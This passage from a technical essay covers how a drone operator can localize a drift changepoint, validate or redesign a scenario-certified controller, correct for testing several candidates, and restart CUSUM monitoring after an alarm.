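If the operator knew when the drift began, some of the detection data might be usable. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct a confidence set for that date after any detector has raised an alarm. They test every possible date t. If the change came before t, the flights just before t should look like the new environment. If it came after t, the flights from t onward should at first look like the old one. Let Aₜ be the largest likelihood ratio in favour of the new environment over any stretch ending just before t, and Bₜ the largest ratio in favour of the old one over any stretch starting at t. The set keeps t if

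max(Aₜ, Bₜ) < 2/(α · rₜ),

where rₜ is an estimate, usually from simulation, of the probability that the detector would have raised no alarm before t without any change.

The set contains the true date of the change with probability at least 1 − α, given that the alarm came after the change. If the detector has a finite average run length, no set of past dates can guarantee this without that condition, because after a false alarm the change has not happened yet.

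In simulations with normal data whose mean rose by one standard deviation after about 500 observations, the sets of possible change dates for α = 10% contained 12.2 dates on average and included the true date 94% of the time. The detection delay averaged 13.2 observations, so the uncertainty about the date was almost as large as the delay. When the detector had only ranges for the old and new means, the sets grew to about 24 dates in the harder cases.

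For the drone, suppose the violation rate was at most 0.05 before the change and at least 0.10 after it. If false alarms were unlikely up to that point, rₜ is close to 1. At the average growth rates, the 90% set then runs from about 77 flights before the change to 145 after it. With a delay of 446 flights, the alarm comes about 300 flights after the latest date in the set.

*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes the need to specify the old and new distributions. The method requires only that the order of observations within each period carries no information, and it compares ranks forward and backward from each date. Saha and Ramdas suggest using the observations after the latest plausible date to retrain or recalibrate a system. This is reasonable for retraining, but a certificate needs more than data from the right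 period. According to the earlier paper, ordinary intervals computed from these observations have no valid coverage, because the data determine where the stretch starts and ends. That paper instead computes a confidence sequence from every plausible date and combines them all.

A similar correction applies to a scenario certificate. Suppose the operator uses the data to choose which of 1,000 possible dates begins a block of 1,000 flights. The probability that at least one block wholly after the change would give a wrong certificate is at most 1,000 × 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about 0.03%, so choosing the date this way adds little risk. The larger risk is that the chosen block begins before the change, because the confidence set rules this out with a probability of only 90% or 99%.

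Beginning the block at the CUSUM's warning is simpler. If the operator decides at the warning to use exactly the next 1,000 flights, later events cannot change which flights are in the sample. The probability of issuing a wrong certificate is then at most β per warning, even if the operator uses the block only when an alarm follows. The table assumes that the environment has settled by the first flight used.

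| First flight in the new sample | Flights still needed after the alarm | Limit on a wrong certificate |
|---|---|---|
| After the alarm | 1,000 | 3 in 10 million |
| After the warning | about 850 | 3 in 10 million per warning |
| After the latest date in the 99% set | about 810 | about 1% |
| After the latest date in the 90% set | about 700 | about 10% |

Starting the block at the warning saves about two weeks with almost no statistical downside. But if the warning is false and the drift begins later, the block mixes data from two environments. An operator who suspects this should start a new block after the alarm.

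Gradual drift has no single change date. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), a paper on monitoring the calibration of predictive models, tested a drift that spread step by step to more of the data. The estimated change date was less accurate than for a sudden global change and tended to fall at the dominant shift rather than the onset.

### The recertification timeline

At ten flights a day and a violation probability of 0.10, the alarm comes about 45 days after the drift. Collecting 1,000 fresh scenarios takes another 100 days. A convex program with 20 variables is usually quick to solve, so one day for computing and checking seems enough. The whole process takes about 1,456 flights.

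| Controller in use after the alarm | Violations before the alarm | Violations after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller, rate 0.10 | 45 | 101 | 146 |
| Fallback, rate 0.02 | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Fallback, rate 0.005 | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The certified level would have allowed about 73 violations over the same flights. Without a fallback, more than two thirds of the violations happen after the operator knows about the problem. The calibrated chart, which needs only 205 flights to detect the drift, would prevent 24 of the 146 violations, while the better fallback prevents 96.

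Redesigning less of the controller shortens the wait. If the operator keeps 15 of the 20 variables at their old values and optimizes only the other five, about 490 scenarios give the same ε and β as 1,000 do for the full design. Alternatively, 640 scenarios are enough for all 20 variables if the operator accepts β = 1%.

### Validating a controller that already exists

Sometimes the operator already has a candidate, such as the controller with a tightened corridor, and only needs to check it. Because the candidate is fixed before the fresh flights begin, the number of variables no longer affects the guarantee. If the candidate violates the constraint r times in n flights, the Clopper–Pearson limit is the violation rate η at which r or fewer violations would have probability β. The true rate exceeds this limit with probability at most β. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario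 Programs with Validation Tests* (Shang and You, 2019) gives an example with 10 violations in 100 trials and β = 10⁻⁶, where the limit is 30.45%. The simpler Chernoff bound gives 36.28%.

A test that allows no violations needs 270 flights to certify a violation rate of at most 5% with β = 10⁻⁶, since 0.95²⁷⁰ ≈ 9.7 × 10⁻⁷. But a controller with a true violation rate of 2% would pass this test only 0.4% of the time. To pass such a controller reliably, the test has to allow some violations, which requires more flights.

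| Route to a 5% certificate | Fresh flights | β | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violations | 270 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.4% |
| At most 37 violations | 1,500 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 91% |
| At most 14 violations | 510 | 0.8% | 91% |
| New design, 20 variables | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | no test needed |
| New design, 5 variables | 490 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | no test needed |

When the confidence parameter β is one in a million, validating a controller of ordinary quality takes longer than designing a new one. Validation is faster only if the operator accepts a β of around 1% or has a much safer candidate controller.

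The detection data can help produce such a candidate. Suppose the operator retunes five variables on the 446 flights before the alarm. If these flights were an ordinary sample, the new violation probability would average at most 5/447, or 1.1%. They aren't, so this bound isn't guaranteed, but a test on fresh flights is valid however the operator found the controller. A limit of five violations in 260 flights gives β just under 1%, and a controller with a violation rate of 1.1% passes about 93% of the time. If it passes, the operator would have a validated controller 26 days after the alarm.

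*On Repetitive Scenario Design* proposes a loop that computes a design from a small sample, tests it on separate draws with some violations allowed, and repeats until a design passes. If each design is good with probability 60% and the test is perfect, the loop needs at most 1.7 rounds on average, and the chance of 23 failures in a row is below one in a billion. The method helps when a large optimization is the bottleneck and draws are easy to obtain. In the running example, designs with a 60% success rate need about 415 scenarios, but their average violation probability can be as high as 4.8%. A test on 510 flights would reject most of them, and each new round would take weeks of flying.

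An operator can combine design and validation data when both come from the same environment. Shang and You derive bounds that depend on both the number of support constraints and the number of violations in validation. In their examples, which concern controller design for an aircraft's lateral motion, the support constraints affect the bound most when the validation sample is small, and the validation results dominate when it is large. After drift, the operator can't combine the old design sample with new validation flights in this way, because the bound assumes that both samples come from the same distribution.

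### Testing several controllers on the same flights

A controller just above the certified level has a 0.8% chance of passing the 510-flight test by luck. If the operator tests ten such controllers on the same flights, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 8.4%, and the operator would then deploy the one that passed by luck. The problem comes from choosing a controller after seeing the results, not from reusing the flights alone.

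One remedy is to divide β by the number of candidates. For ten candidates and a total β of 1%, each must pass at 0.1%, for example with at most 18 violations in 700 flights. A controller with a violation rate of 2% passes this test about 88% of the time, so choosing among ten candidates requires about 190 extra flights.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* divides the error probability by eight to choose among eight sample sizes after looking at the outcomes. To choose how many line outages to skip, it instead tests the candidate thresholds in a fixed order, strictest first, and stops at the first failure. This needs no division, because a wrong approval can occur only if the first unsafe candidate in the order passes its own test. A drone operator could do the same with controllers ordered in advance from most to least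 cautious. Dubey and Huo count every attempt at a certificate against a single error budget, including attempts the operator discards.

### Learning how many scenarios to use

An operator who redesigns repeatedly can use earlier rounds to estimate how many scenarios the next design needs. In *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, Berger and Jungers assume that the violation probability of a design based on N scenarios follows a Beta(θ, N − θ + 1) distribution, where the complexity θ is unknown. After each design, they measure its violation probability, update their estimate of θ by maximum likelihood, and choose the smallest N that meets the target with the desired confidence.

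If exactly d scenarios always determine the solution, θ provably converges to d and the sample size N ends up within one of the best value. The proof assumes a fixed distribution. In a test with d = 20, the target was for 90% of designs to have a violation probability of at most 10%. Over 1,000 rounds, θ approached 20 and almost 90% of the designs met that limit. In a 400-variable problem whose complexity varied greatly from sample to sample, θ did not settle and fewer designs met the limit than intended.

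The method needs the violation probability of every past design. Where Berger and Jungers could not calculate it, they estimated it from 10,000 extra draws. A drone operator would need almost three years of flying to collect that many, so the method suits systems with a trustworthy simulator. The method's 90% is a frequency over many designs, which is much weaker than the confidence of the certificate in the running example.

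### Repairing learned controllers

Biased data can be useful for retraining neural-network controllers. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) run a controller with a learned barrier function and collect the states where the system is unsafe or the barrier function violates one of its conditions. They then retrain both networks on these states. Barrier conditions often fail before the system becomes unsafe, so the method also finds states that lead to unsafe ones.

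The test used a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 others. The drone originally spent 93.99% of the time outside the unsafe region. Retraining only on unsafe states raised this to 96.61%, and also retraining on states that broke a barrier condition raised it to 99.13%. The share of time in which the barrier function met its condition on how its value changes rose from 45% to 91%.

Yu and colleagues state that the repaired controller has no guarantee and could in principle be worse than the original, although it never was in their experiments. Cao and colleagues also propose reusing the runs that caused alarms as counterexamples, but note that repeated testing and retraining cannot guarantee that the barrier function is valid everywhere in a stochastic system. A repaired controller therefore needs validation on fresh runs. The safety figures above are averages over 50 runs and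 measure time, not the share of runs with a violation. Even if none of the 50 runs had violated the constraint, they would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that the probability of a violation in a run is at most 5.8%.

### Restarting the monitor

When the new controller enters service, the operator restarts the CUSUM and replays each new flight through that controller. As with the first certificate, the operator must exclude the 1,000 design flights from this record. Flights made while the operator was computing and checking the design can be included because they did not influence it.

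A reset is appropriate when a new certificate follows an alarm. If the operator replaces a controller in a routine upgrade without an alarm, a reset discards evidence. If M is 3,000 on the day of the upgrade, rebuilding that evidence takes about 390 flights at a violation probability of 0.10. Dubey and Huo instead run one betting process across all configurations, using each configuration's certified limit in the factors. This process tests the claim that every configuration has kept to its limit. However many upgrades there are, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the betting test's allowance plus the total error budget for the certificates. In one of their experiments, the process detected changes that a monitor restarted at each upgrade missed. The CUSUM can also continue through an upgrade, because its run-length guarantee requires only that each flight's violation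 probability, given the past, stays within the limit used for that flight.

The guarantee does not cover recovery after an alarm. By then, the test has already rejected the claim that every configuration stayed within its limit, and continuing the test would provide no specific information about the new controller.

### When the environment keeps moving

A new fixed certificate is useful only if the environment has stopped changing. Suppose the distribution of disturbances moves by 0.01 in total variation distance every 100 flights, and the operator collects one scenario per flight. By the time the operator has 1,000 scenarios, they are 500 flights old on average. A controller that violates the constraint on 5% of flights under the average conditions of the sample could violate it on up to 10% of flights on its first day in service.

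The operator can check whether the environment is still drifting by comparing the first and last 500 flights in the new sample. The old controller's violation rate is a poor guide, because the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about two percentage points. Its margins are more informative. If their standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the difference in mean margin has a standard error of only 0.03 metres, so a fall of 0.1 metres would be detectable. Such a fall would raise the old controller's violation probability from 0.10 to 0.14. If the margins are still shifting, the operator should not issue the certificate, even if the scenario program has a solution.

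Some systems can get a new certificate for each short period. The grid-screening method does this for every control window, which is possible because a grid has many possible outages to check at any moment. With a single operating point, its random sample of outages is small and it has to check many outages in full. Combining several consecutive operating points tightens the limits, but one certificate then covers a longer period, during which conditions may change. A drone operator gets only one observation per flight, and ten flights a day are too few to certify that day's weather at 5%. Until the margins stabilize, the drone has to stay on the ground or use a fallback whose safety does not depend on a recent sample.
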